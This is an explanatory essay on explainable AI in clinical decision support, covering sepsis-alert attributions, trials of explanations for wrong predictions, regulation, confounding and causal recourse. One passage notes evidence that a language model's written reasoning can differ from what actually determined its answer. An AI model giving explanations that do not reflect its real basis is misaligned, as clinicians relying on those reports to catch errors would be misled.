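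Readability also has limits. A weighted sum with 80 correlated inputs is hard to interpret, since it might give one lactate value a weight of +5 and a duplicate a weight of −3. No simple formula over pixels would mean anything to a radiologist. Some networks instead compare parts of a scan with stored examples, but their measure of similarity may be as hard to interpret as any other hidden layer. Hospitals also already use many complex models, which somebody has to audit with the tools available.

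These objections are much stronger for scans than for tables of laboratory values. The developers of a sepsis alert can train a readable model alongside a complex one with little extra work, and should choose the complex one only if it is clearly more accurate on new patients. They would still have to validate the readable model, since even a weighted sum can perform poorly, as Epic's first model did in Michigan.

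### What a correct attribution allows a clinician to conclude

If the software has made no errors, "lactate +30" on the screen means that this model scores this patient 50 points higher than a reference patient with normal readings, and that the Shapley rule assigns 30 of those points to lactate. None of these details can be left out, because a different model, reference or fill-in rule could change the number.

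A feature-level explanation describes how the model reached its score, not the patient's physiology. It doesn't show that the patient has sepsis, that the laboratory measured the lactate correctly, or that lowering the lactate would make the patient safer. If the model relied on antibiotic orders, an order could also receive 30 points, and that attribution would be just as correct even though antibiotics don't cause sepsis.

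## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction

A correct attribution shows how a model reached its score, so it should also show when the model relied on a bad reason. For example, a confidence score would probably not have revealed the error for the man with the open fracture. But if the screen lists the antibiotic order as the main reason for his high score, the doctor who ordered the antibiotics for the fracture can dismiss the alert in seconds.

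For explanations to work as a general check on errors, four things have to be true:

1. The explanation shows what the prediction really depends on.
2. When the prediction is wrong, its basis looks wrong to a clinician.
3. The clinician has the time and knowledge to notice.
4. Having noticed, the clinician overrides the prediction.

Errors can go uncaught at every step, so explanations may prevent few of them even when each step has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. The explanation is faithful in 70 of them, the basis for the prediction looks odd in 35 of those, and the clinician notices 20 and overrides 15, so the explanations prevent 15 of the 100 errors. They may also cause a few, since a clinician may override a correct prediction whose explanation looks odd.

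Some wrong predictions have explanations that look sensible. The man of 60 in the early hours of sepsis, for example, got a low score because his readings were nearly normal, which would reassure a doctor too. Also, when no alert fires, the system usually shows no reasons, so most missed cases would come without an explanation.

### Where the law relies on explanations

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from three weeks earlier.

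The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what inputs it needs, and how they built and validated it. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram isn't exempt from device regulation, partly because clinicians can't find out which variables drove the recommendation. A feature-level explanation could provide that information, but most of what the FDA asks for concerns the data and the validation. Software that analyses medical images is a device in any case, so adding a heat map can't exempt it.

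The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the law's condition on independent review, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to check the basis for its recommendations. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. The agency's list of devices includes software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm. The guidance is not binding, and failing the condition only means that the software is subject to FDA oversight. According to National Law Review, the January revision dropped most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed another of the law's conditions, but added urgency as a consideration in the discussion of independent review.

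Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias (July 2026 text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but doesn't require any particular kind of explanation.

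AI-enabled medical devices can still count as high-risk under the EU AI Act after this year's amendments, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the date the postponed high-risk rules start to apply to them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Contextual causes such as time pressure remain even when a nurse knows about the bias.

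### What audits by developers have found

Explanations have a better record with developers, who can study thousands of cases without time pressure. The best-known audit is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using public collections like those used to train many published models. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different sources, so a network could do well by recognizing the source. The networks classified held-out images from the same collections almost perfectly but did much worse on images from elsewhere.

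Saliency maps helped explain the drop. They highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also edited images, for example by swapping the side markers, and found that the networks' outputs changed.

This audit shows that an explanation can expose a shortcut under favourable conditions. The drop in accuracy had already made the researchers suspicious, and they could look for a pattern across many maps. If a model's maps highlight the side marker in 300 of 1,000 images, a developer who counts them will find the problem, but a radiologist, who sees one map at a time, may reasonably take a bright spot in one corner for noise.

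Explanations are less likely to help when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a false clue to one of the labels (a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background) in images, including X-rays, and trained networks on them. They then tried feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and methods that list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

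These methods were ineffective at revealing a clue that the user didn't already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as the blur. A map can highlight a tag because it occupies one spot, but a blur covers the whole background, which leaves no single place to mark. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a network relied on the clue when it did not. A map alone therefore can't establish whether a model relies on a clue without a further test, such as editing the image.

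### Vignettes with deliberately wrong predictions

To test whether clinicians notice wrong predictions, researchers have to show them some. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using deliberately biased models. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Each viewed up to nine vignettes, short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231).

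Each biased model relied on something irrelevant. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and another gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with obesity. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray, and for the biased models they highlighted areas with little bearing on the disease. Clinicians therefore had a fair chance of noticing the bias from the explanations.

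| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians were 2.3 percentage points more accurate on the biased predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Because this interval is compatible with a modest benefit, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) slightly overstates the result when it says that explanations failed to mitigate the harm. But even a gain of 7.2 points would restore less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

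The experiment doesn't show which step failed. About two-thirds of the participants didn't know that a model could be biased in this way, so many may not have understood what a strange heat map meant. They also weren't radiologists, who might have seen more quickly that the highlighted area was irrelevant. But a hospital that installs such a model for its general medical staff would face the same difficulty. Training might help.

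Jacobs and colleagues found a similar problem with treatment choices in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They showed patient vignettes to 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, some with a model's recommendation and some without. The recommendations were right or wrong by an expert panel's standard, and came with various kinds of explanation. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did without a recommendation.

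A simple explanation may be persuasive because it is easy to follow. This result needs caution because it compares explained errors with no advice at all, so part of the harm would come from the wrong recommendation itself. Experts also often disagree about the best antidepressant for a patient, so a "wrong" recommendation is harder to define here than a wrong diagnosis that a later test can reveal.

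### Written explanations from a language model

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, answering in free text. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

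The radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Readers can check this conclusion against the table, which gives the share of radiologists' answers that matched GPT-4's diagnosis. For the list, it counts only the top diagnosis.

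| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether it came with a faulty step-by-step argument or with no explanation. They rejected wrong diagnoses more often with the argument than with the list. They didn't seem to use the argument to check the diagnosis. If they had, a faulty argument should have made them more doubtful, but they accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the argument for it was wrong (94.0% against 90.8%).

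The step-by-step group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That one extra correct answer could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference in accuracy between the two groups, if 90% of radiologists followed it and all of them would otherwise have missed the case.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. That restriction leaves fewer cases and removes some in which the advice mattered most, so the second result doesn't prove that the format was useless. The data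 on wrong diagnoses are also limited, since the step-by-step format had only four.

The list did poorly even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. A sepsis alert that lists five reasons for its score might have the same effect. A nurse could take them for all the relevant facts about the patient, although the list covers only the inputs the model had.

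Faithfulness is also a concern with written arguments. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that a language model's written explanation can differ from what determined its answer. A radiologist might then find no fault with the argument and still learn nothing about what caused the error.

### Results in favour of explanations

Some experiments report better decisions with explained predictions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 telehealth providers judged from a photograph and a list of symptoms whether a patient had strep throat. They had the Centor score, a standard checklist, for four cases and a mock-up of an AI system for another four. The mock-up supported its prediction with performance figures, a bar chart of the features that contributed, or pictures of similar throats.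 The providers were more accurate with the AI system than with the Centor score.

However, every AI prediction in the experiment was correct by design, so a provider who copied all four would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that correct advice helps, but it can't show whether an explanation helps providers notice wrong advice. It also had no group that saw the AI prediction without supporting information. Providers agreed with the AI system more often than with the checklist but trusted it less, and they asked for more confirmatory tests.

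*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding explanations to AI predictions in a study of neurosurgeons. The 35 readers judged 25 scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The predictions accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point improvement. The other 0.8 points would be about 7 of 875 readings if every reader judged all 25 scans.

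Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 and systematically reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. They rated only 8 of the studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. They admit that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a result from six colleagues in one department is a weak guide to what other clinicians would do. They also excluded 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

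The review found that feature attributions, including heat maps, mostly improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, clinicians made better decisions when they saw similar past cases or explanations in clinical concepts, such as the irregular border of a mole. A plausible reason is that these explanations contain evidence about the patient. A doctor can compare the new scan with scans of three confirmed cancers and disagree with the model, without having to work out what a coloured patch on a heat map means.

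These findings come from a small and uneven set of studies, so they are better used to guide further research than to rank methods. They do suggest that developers shouldn't rely on clinicians' approval instead of testing accuracy. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although one format led most of them to accept wrong diagnoses.

### The "false hope" debate

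The main objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is that a heat map shows which part of an image affected the score, but not what about that part mattered. If the map for a pneumonia prediction highlights the lower left lung, the model may have responded to hazy tissue, the edge of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would notice. The clinician has to guess which, and people tend to guess whatever makes sense to them. An explanation may therefore reassure a clinician about a prediction they should not trust.

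They accept that explanations can help find general patterns in a model's behaviour, as in the COVID-19 audit. For decisions about individual patients, they would rather rely on thorough validation in varied populations. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

Even after a hospital has validated a model, doctors have to decide what to do about each alert, as defenders of explanations can point out. Most of the invented sepsis alert's warnings are false, however carefully the hospital has validated it, so doctors need a way to decide which ones to believe. But the experiments with biased and wrong predictions give little sign that feature attributions meet this need.

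A better objection to the comparison with drugs is that drugs normally reach patients after randomized trials, whereas hardly any AI devices have comparable evidence about patients' outcomes. Doctors who can't rely on trial evidence have more reason to want some other check. Ghassemi and colleagues could reply that this is an argument for running the trials, and that an unreliable check may be worse than none if it makes people less careful.

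The main question is probably whether explanations make people less careful, and the evidence is mixed. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians with explanations did slightly better on both standard and biased predictions, so there was no sign of added harm. The antidepressant study suggests the opposite, at least for simple explanations of wrong advice. In both studies, the explanations were heat maps or short texts that a program had attached to a model's output. The criticism applies much less to a simple points score, because the explanation is the model itself.

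### Explanations and failure warnings compared

A hospital could instead display a warning when a prediction is probably wrong. Clinicians would then take a fresh look at the patient in the flagged cases, whereas explanations require them to judge the model's reasoning in every case. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, a confidence score flagged 235, which included about 55 of the 100 errors. Radiologists relying on explanations to find errors would have to inspect all 1,000.

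But warnings miss confident errors, so the two methods can catch different patients in the invented department:

| Patient | Failure warning | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open fracture, antibiotics ordered, no sepsis | Probably absent, since the model is confident | Lists the antibiotic order, which the doctor can discount |
| Readings that fit both sepsis and dehydration | Probably present | Lists plausible reasons, whichever answer is right |
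| Early sepsis with nearly normal readings | Probably absent | Lists reassuring readings |

Neither method helps with the last patient, who needs a doctor's own suspicion or a new test. A combined display could in principle reveal the errors for the other two. But it could also be too much to read during a busy shift, and a clinician who sees a sensible list of reasons might ignore the warning beside it.

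Direct comparisons are hard to find. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. For each examination, the radiographers first gave their own answer, then saw a heat map, and then saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The model was right in only 12 of the 21 examinations. Always answering "no pathology" would have been equally accurate, because 12 of the examinations were normal.

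The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the model was wrong or for students on the abnormal images. Participants also reported less trust in the model by the end. Everyone saw the heat map before the percentage, so the design doesn't separate the effects of the two displays. A percentage also leaves the reader to decide what value is too low, so it is not quite a failure warning.

A proper comparison would randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, with an explanation, with a warning, or with both. The cases would need to include confident errors as well as uncertain ones, since a test set with only one kind would favour one of the displays. Researchers could also replace some explanations with false ones, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did in ten cases, to see whether clinicians read them.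 They should report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. A display that makes clinicians reject 10% of all advice would catch some errors, but if the model is right 90% of the time, clinicians could easily lose more correct answers than they gain.

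## Why a feature that drives a prediction may not be worth treating

A doctor can change a patient's temperature, heart rate or lactate level without helping the patient. This matters because a clinician who trusts an alert and finds its explanation sensible still has to choose a treatment, and the features in the explanation can look like a list of things to treat. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) argues in favour of explanations partly because early warnings that name the factors behind each prediction help doctors concentrate on the ones they can modify.

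It helps to separate three statements:

- This feature raised the patient's score.
- Changing this input would change the score.
- Treating this would help the patient.

A feature attribution supports only the statement about what raised the score. A developer can find out whether the score would change by running the model again with a different value for the feature. Whether treatment would help depends on its causal effect, the difference it makes to the patient's outcome. The table applies the three statements to the invented alert and a patient with sepsis.

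| Feature | Raised the score | Changing the input would lower the score | Treating it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Often, with fluids or drugs |
| Fever | Yes | Yes | Little, because the infection remains |
| Age of 85 | Yes | Yes | Nobody can treat it |
| Antibiotic order | Yes | Yes | Cancelling it could kill the patient |
| Infected catheter, which the model has no input for | No | No | Yes, by removing it |

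### Asthma and the priest's visit

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project, which Cooper and colleagues reported in 1997. It tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one model, a set of readable rules, learned that asthma patients were less likely to die. This pattern was in the records because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

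The project's neural networks were more accurate than its simpler models. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team rejected the networks because, although it could have corrected the asthma problem, it could not see what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which contained the same asthma error, because anyone could find and change its asthma weight.

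Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to build a more accurate readable model, a generalized additive model with extra terms for a few pairs of inputs. It also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with the last two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Developers can edit such a model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Experts have to judge where to redraw the curve, because doctors rarely withheld intensive care from patients with asthma, so the records contain little information about how they would fare without it.

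In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the unedited model was correct for a health insurer but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit one of them needs to know what would happen if the care changed, and the same prediction can't be used for both.

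The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicts what doctors know. They could miss a misleading pattern that matches their expectations, even in a readable model. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves still describe correlations and would change if developers added or removed inputs. Their model also predicts a lower risk for patients who haven't had a blood urea nitrogen test, which checks kidney function. This is probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, but skipping it would not lower anyone's risk.

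*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a visit from a priest, taken from *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*. In that 2020 study, Deasy, Liò and Ercole trained a neural network on every chart entry, laboratory result and fluid measurement in the records of more than 21,000 intensive-care patients. Given 48 hours of data, the network predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.85. The entries that strongly indicated death included instructions about resuscitation, the transfer of consent to a next of kin and a visit by the priest. Staff arrange these things because they already expect the patient to die.

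Deasy and colleagues call such features tautologies and suggest that clinicians can skip them in the model's ranked list. A priest's visit is easy to dismiss because nobody believes that preventing it would save the patient. A high dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, is much harder to dismiss because it looks like a physiological cause of the outcome, even though it also reflects the doctors' view of how ill the patient is.

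### How a helpful treatment can look like a risk

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same infection, 1,000 severe cases and 1,000 mild. Doctors gave a certain drug to most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
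| All | 900 | 245 (27%) | 1,100 | 190 (17%) |

Treated patients did better among both severe and less severe cases, yet 27% of all treated patients died, against 17% of the untreated. The overall death rate was higher with treatment because most of the treated patients were severe cases. A model given data on who received the drug but not on who was severely ill will therefore predict a higher risk of death for treated patients.

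The model is well calibrated, since 27% of treated patients do die, and it would pass validation at any hospital that prescribes the drug in the same way. Its explanation is also correct. The overall death rate is 21.8%, so with the drug as the only input, the Shapley value for a treated patient is +5.5 percentage points. But a doctor who withheld the drug because of this value would raise a severely ill patient's risk of death from 30% to 50%, if severity is the only relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

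Severity is a confounder here, a factor that influences both who gets the treatment and who dies. To remove its influence, researchers compare patients of equal severity and then average over the whole population:

effect = Σ_s *P*(*s*) × [*P*(death | treated, *s*) − *P*(death | untreated, *s*)]

With half the patients in each group, this gives ½ × (30 − 50) + ½ × (5 − 10) = −12.5 percentage points. 17.5% of patients would die if all of them received the drug, compared with 30% if none did.

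Adding severity to the model's inputs would solve the problem in this example, but an additional input can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the drug saves lives entirely by lowering lactate within six hours, and the developers include the lactate level measured at six hours. Among patients with the same level, the drug makes no further difference, so a model can predict accurately while giving the drug no weight. To estimate a treatment's effect, researchers have to leave out measurements that the treatment has changed, even though including them can make predictions more accurate.

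### Counterfactual explanations

Some systems give a different kind of explanation, which sounds more like advice. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would change the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the search for the nearest one as

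*x*′ = argmin_*x* dist(*x*, *x*₀), subject to *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*₀) and *x* ∈ *P*

Here *x*₀ is the patient's actual readings, *h* is the model's decision, dist measures how far apart two sets of readings are, and *P* is the set of plausible readings. The program searches for the plausible readings closest to the patient's own that would lead to a different decision.

A simplified sepsis alert might give 10 points for each degree of temperature above 37°C and 8 points for each unit of lactate above 1, and fire at 40 points. A patient with a temperature of 39.5°C and a lactate of 4 would get 25 + 24 = 49 points, so the alert would fire. If the explanation may change only one reading, by as little as possible and to one decimal place, it can be either that the alert would not have fired at a temperature of 38.5°C or that it would not have fired at a lactate of 2.8.

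Which candidate is nearer depends on how distance is measured. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for temperature and 1.5 for lactate, the temperature has to change by 1.25 standard deviations and the lactate by only 0.8, so the explanation uses lactate. If distance is measured as a percentage of the original value, the temperature has to change by only 2.5% and the lactate by 30%, so the explanation uses temperature. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open and recommend showing several different counterfactuals.

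A counterfactual explanation describes only the relationships a model has learned, which need not hold in reality, and a program can produce one without any knowledge of cause and effect. The same search methods can produce adversarial images, in which changes too small for a person to see alter a classifier's output. For a chest X-ray, the nearest counterfactual might therefore be a faint pattern of noise that is of no use to a radiologist.

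Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging a decision than for choosing a treatment. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes an explanation used to contest a decision, which has to reflect the model, from a recommendation, which has to reflect the world in which people will act on it. The man with the open fracture would not have triggered an alert without the antibiotic order. That gives his doctor a good reason to dismiss the alert, but it would be dangerous to take it as advice to cancel the antibiotics.

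### From explanations to interventions

Much of the research on this problem comes from lending, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to do to get the loan. Researchers use the term "recourse" for actions that would reverse the decision. Karimi and colleagues show why a counterfactual explanation is a poor guide to recourse. Suppose, for example, that a bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. A counterfactual explanation would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

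But in the example, people save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary also raises savings. To calculate the effect of a raise, the program first subtracts 30% of this applicant's $75,000 salary, or $22,500, from their $25,000 in savings. The remaining $2,500 must come from elsewhere, so the program keeps it fixed. If the salary rises to $85,000, savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. The total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

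Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of readings:

*A*′ = argmin_*A* cost(*A*; *x*₀), subject to *h*(*x*_*A*) ≠ *h*(*x*₀)

where *x*_*A* is the person's situation after the actions *A* and all their consequences for the other inputs. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is, in general, guaranteed to produce the promised result only if those features affect none of the others. Hardly any clinical reading meets that condition. Fluids that restore a patient's blood pressure, for instance, often also slow the heart and help to clear lactate, so separate targets for the three readings would exaggerate what the doctor has to do.

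Changing one input can also change others, which can cancel the benefit. For example, a counterfactual explanation might recommend moving a rice paddy to a higher altitude, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres, and this can leave the predicted yield unchanged. Predicting such effects requires equations for how each input affects the others, and assumes there are no hidden confounders.

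### Lowering the score without treating the infection

Knowing exactly how the inputs affect one another isn't enough to choose a treatment when the aim is to change the model's decision. In the simplified alert, paracetamol might lower the patient's temperature from 39.5 to 38.3. The score would then drop from 49 to 37 and the alert would clear, but the bacteria would still be multiplying. A program that looks for the easiest way to clear the alert would correctly predict all the effects on the score and recommend paracetamol.

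Antibiotics have the opposite problem. They are the right treatment, but an hour after the first dose, the temperature and lactate may not have changed, so the score would still be 49. If the alert also counts antibiotic orders, ordering them raises the score.

König and colleagues call a change in the decision acceptance and a change in the underlying condition improvement. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep visitors with a high risk of Covid out. A visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops, which change the prediction but not the infection. Their method searches for the cheapest action that makes improvement likely enough:

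minimise cost(*a*, *x*₀), subject to *P*(*Y* = 1 | do(*a*), *x*₀) ≥ *γ*

*Y* = 1 is the favourable outcome, *γ* is the required probability, and do(*a*) means that somebody carries out action *a* rather than just observing the corresponding readings. The method can only recommend changing causes of the outcome, so it could recommend vaccination but not cough drops.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) required each action to improve both the prediction and the outcome. The same researchers later dropped the prediction requirement because it could rule out useful actions that the model fails to recognise. In the antibiotics example, requiring treatment to lower the score within the hour would exclude the treatment that works.

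König and colleagues compared the three approaches on four data sets with known causal structure, using 200 people in each of ten runs. One data set imitated a real Covid screening model, with causes such as vaccination and symptoms such as fever. On the three data sets where people could easily change the prediction without changing their real condition, counterfactual explanations and Karimi's causal recourse improved almost nobody's condition. The new method reliably improved it, although its recommendations took more effort. Its recommendations were also much more likely to produce the desired prediction from another model of similar accuracy trained on the same data, which matters because developers retrain models regularly. However, the data were synthetic or partly synthetic, and the program received correct causal knowledge, which the researchers admit is rarely available in practice.

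The full method needs an equation for every causal relation. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) also describes a version that needs only a diagram of what causes what. This version is less accurate because it uses average effects. In the Covid example, it could estimate how well vaccination works for people with the same postcode, but it couldn't account for a visitor's current symptoms.

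More recent work asks what happens when many people follow the recommendations and the developers then retrain the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse this for linear models, in which the recommended action has a simple formula:

*a*′ = (*κ*/2) *C*⁻¹ *G*_x *w*

*w* contains the model's weights, *G*_x describes how each action spreads through the features, *C* is the cost of acting, and *κ* sets how strongly people respond. The formula leaves out the action's effect on the true outcome, so its recommendations include any low-cost action that moves the score, whether or not it helps.

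Their remedy is to retrain the model on data that include people's responses, until retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining reaches this point if people don't respond too strongly, and report that on credit data it reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. These results come from a preprint about lending, and the remedy would be awkward in a hospital. If nurses routinely gave paracetamol to clear alerts, temperature would become less informative and retraining would reduce its weight, even though fever is a useful sign of infection. König and colleagues had already objected that such changes can make a model less accurate, so they preferred to change the recommendation instead of the model.

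### Causal Shapley values

Researchers have also tried to build causal knowledge into feature attributions. König and colleagues cite several such efforts, including work by Frye, by Heskes and by Wang, each with colleagues. Ordinary Shapley values depend on the model's average score when only some readings are known. The causal version asks instead what the average score would be if somebody set those readings to the patient's values and the change spread to everything they affect:

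*v*(*S*) = *E*[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)]

For example, the earlier alert with two inputs gives a score of 30% for a high lactate alone, 20% for a low blood pressure alone and 60% for both. Of past patients with a low blood pressure, 80% also had a high lactate.

Suppose that low blood pressure raises lactate. If blood pressure were set low, 80% of patients would develop a high lactate, as in the records, and the average score would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 52%. Setting lactate high would not change blood pressure, which would still be low in 20% of patients, so the average score would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36%. Each feature's contribution is measured from the overall average of 19.2% and, as usual, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be set. This gives ½ × (16.8 + 8) = 12.4 points for lactate and ½ × (32.8 + 24) = 28.4 for blood pressure. The table also gives the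 results under two other assumptions.

| Assumption | Lactate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure raises lactate | +12.4 | +28.4 |
| High lactate lowers blood pressure | +33.4 | +7.4 |
| Neither affects the other, and an infection causes both | +24.4 | +16.4 |

The records, the model and the patient are the same in every row, so the data can't show which row is right. Determining that requires physiology or experiments. The last row matches the result of the ordinary marginal rule. In severe shock, the influence probably runs both ways, because poor circulation raises lactate and the acid that builds up can weaken the heart. König and colleagues list such loops among the difficult open problems for their approach.

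Causal Shapley values can help a clinician see that several abnormal readings, which an ordinary attribution would list separately, stem from one problem. But they still divide up the model's score. Even with a perfect causal diagram, fever would receive credit in the simplified alert, and paracetamol would still be the wrong treatment.

### What would justify an action

To recommend a treatment on the basis of data, a hospital needs five things that a feature-level explanation doesn't provide:

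1. A defined intervention. "Lower the lactate" is too vague, because fluids and dialysis can both lower it and have different effects on the patient. "Give a litre of fluid within the next hour" is specific enough to test.
2. An outcome that matters to the patient, such as survival to 28 days.
3. Random assignment to treatment, or a record of every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
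4. Similar patients in the data, some who received the treatment and some who didn't.
5. A comparison of the expected benefit with the expected harm.

The asthma case fails on the fourth point. If doctors sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the records would contain no asthma patients treated differently to compare them with, even if the hospital added thousands more patients. A program could still produce an estimate by making the dangerous assumption that asthma patients would respond to home treatment as other patients do.

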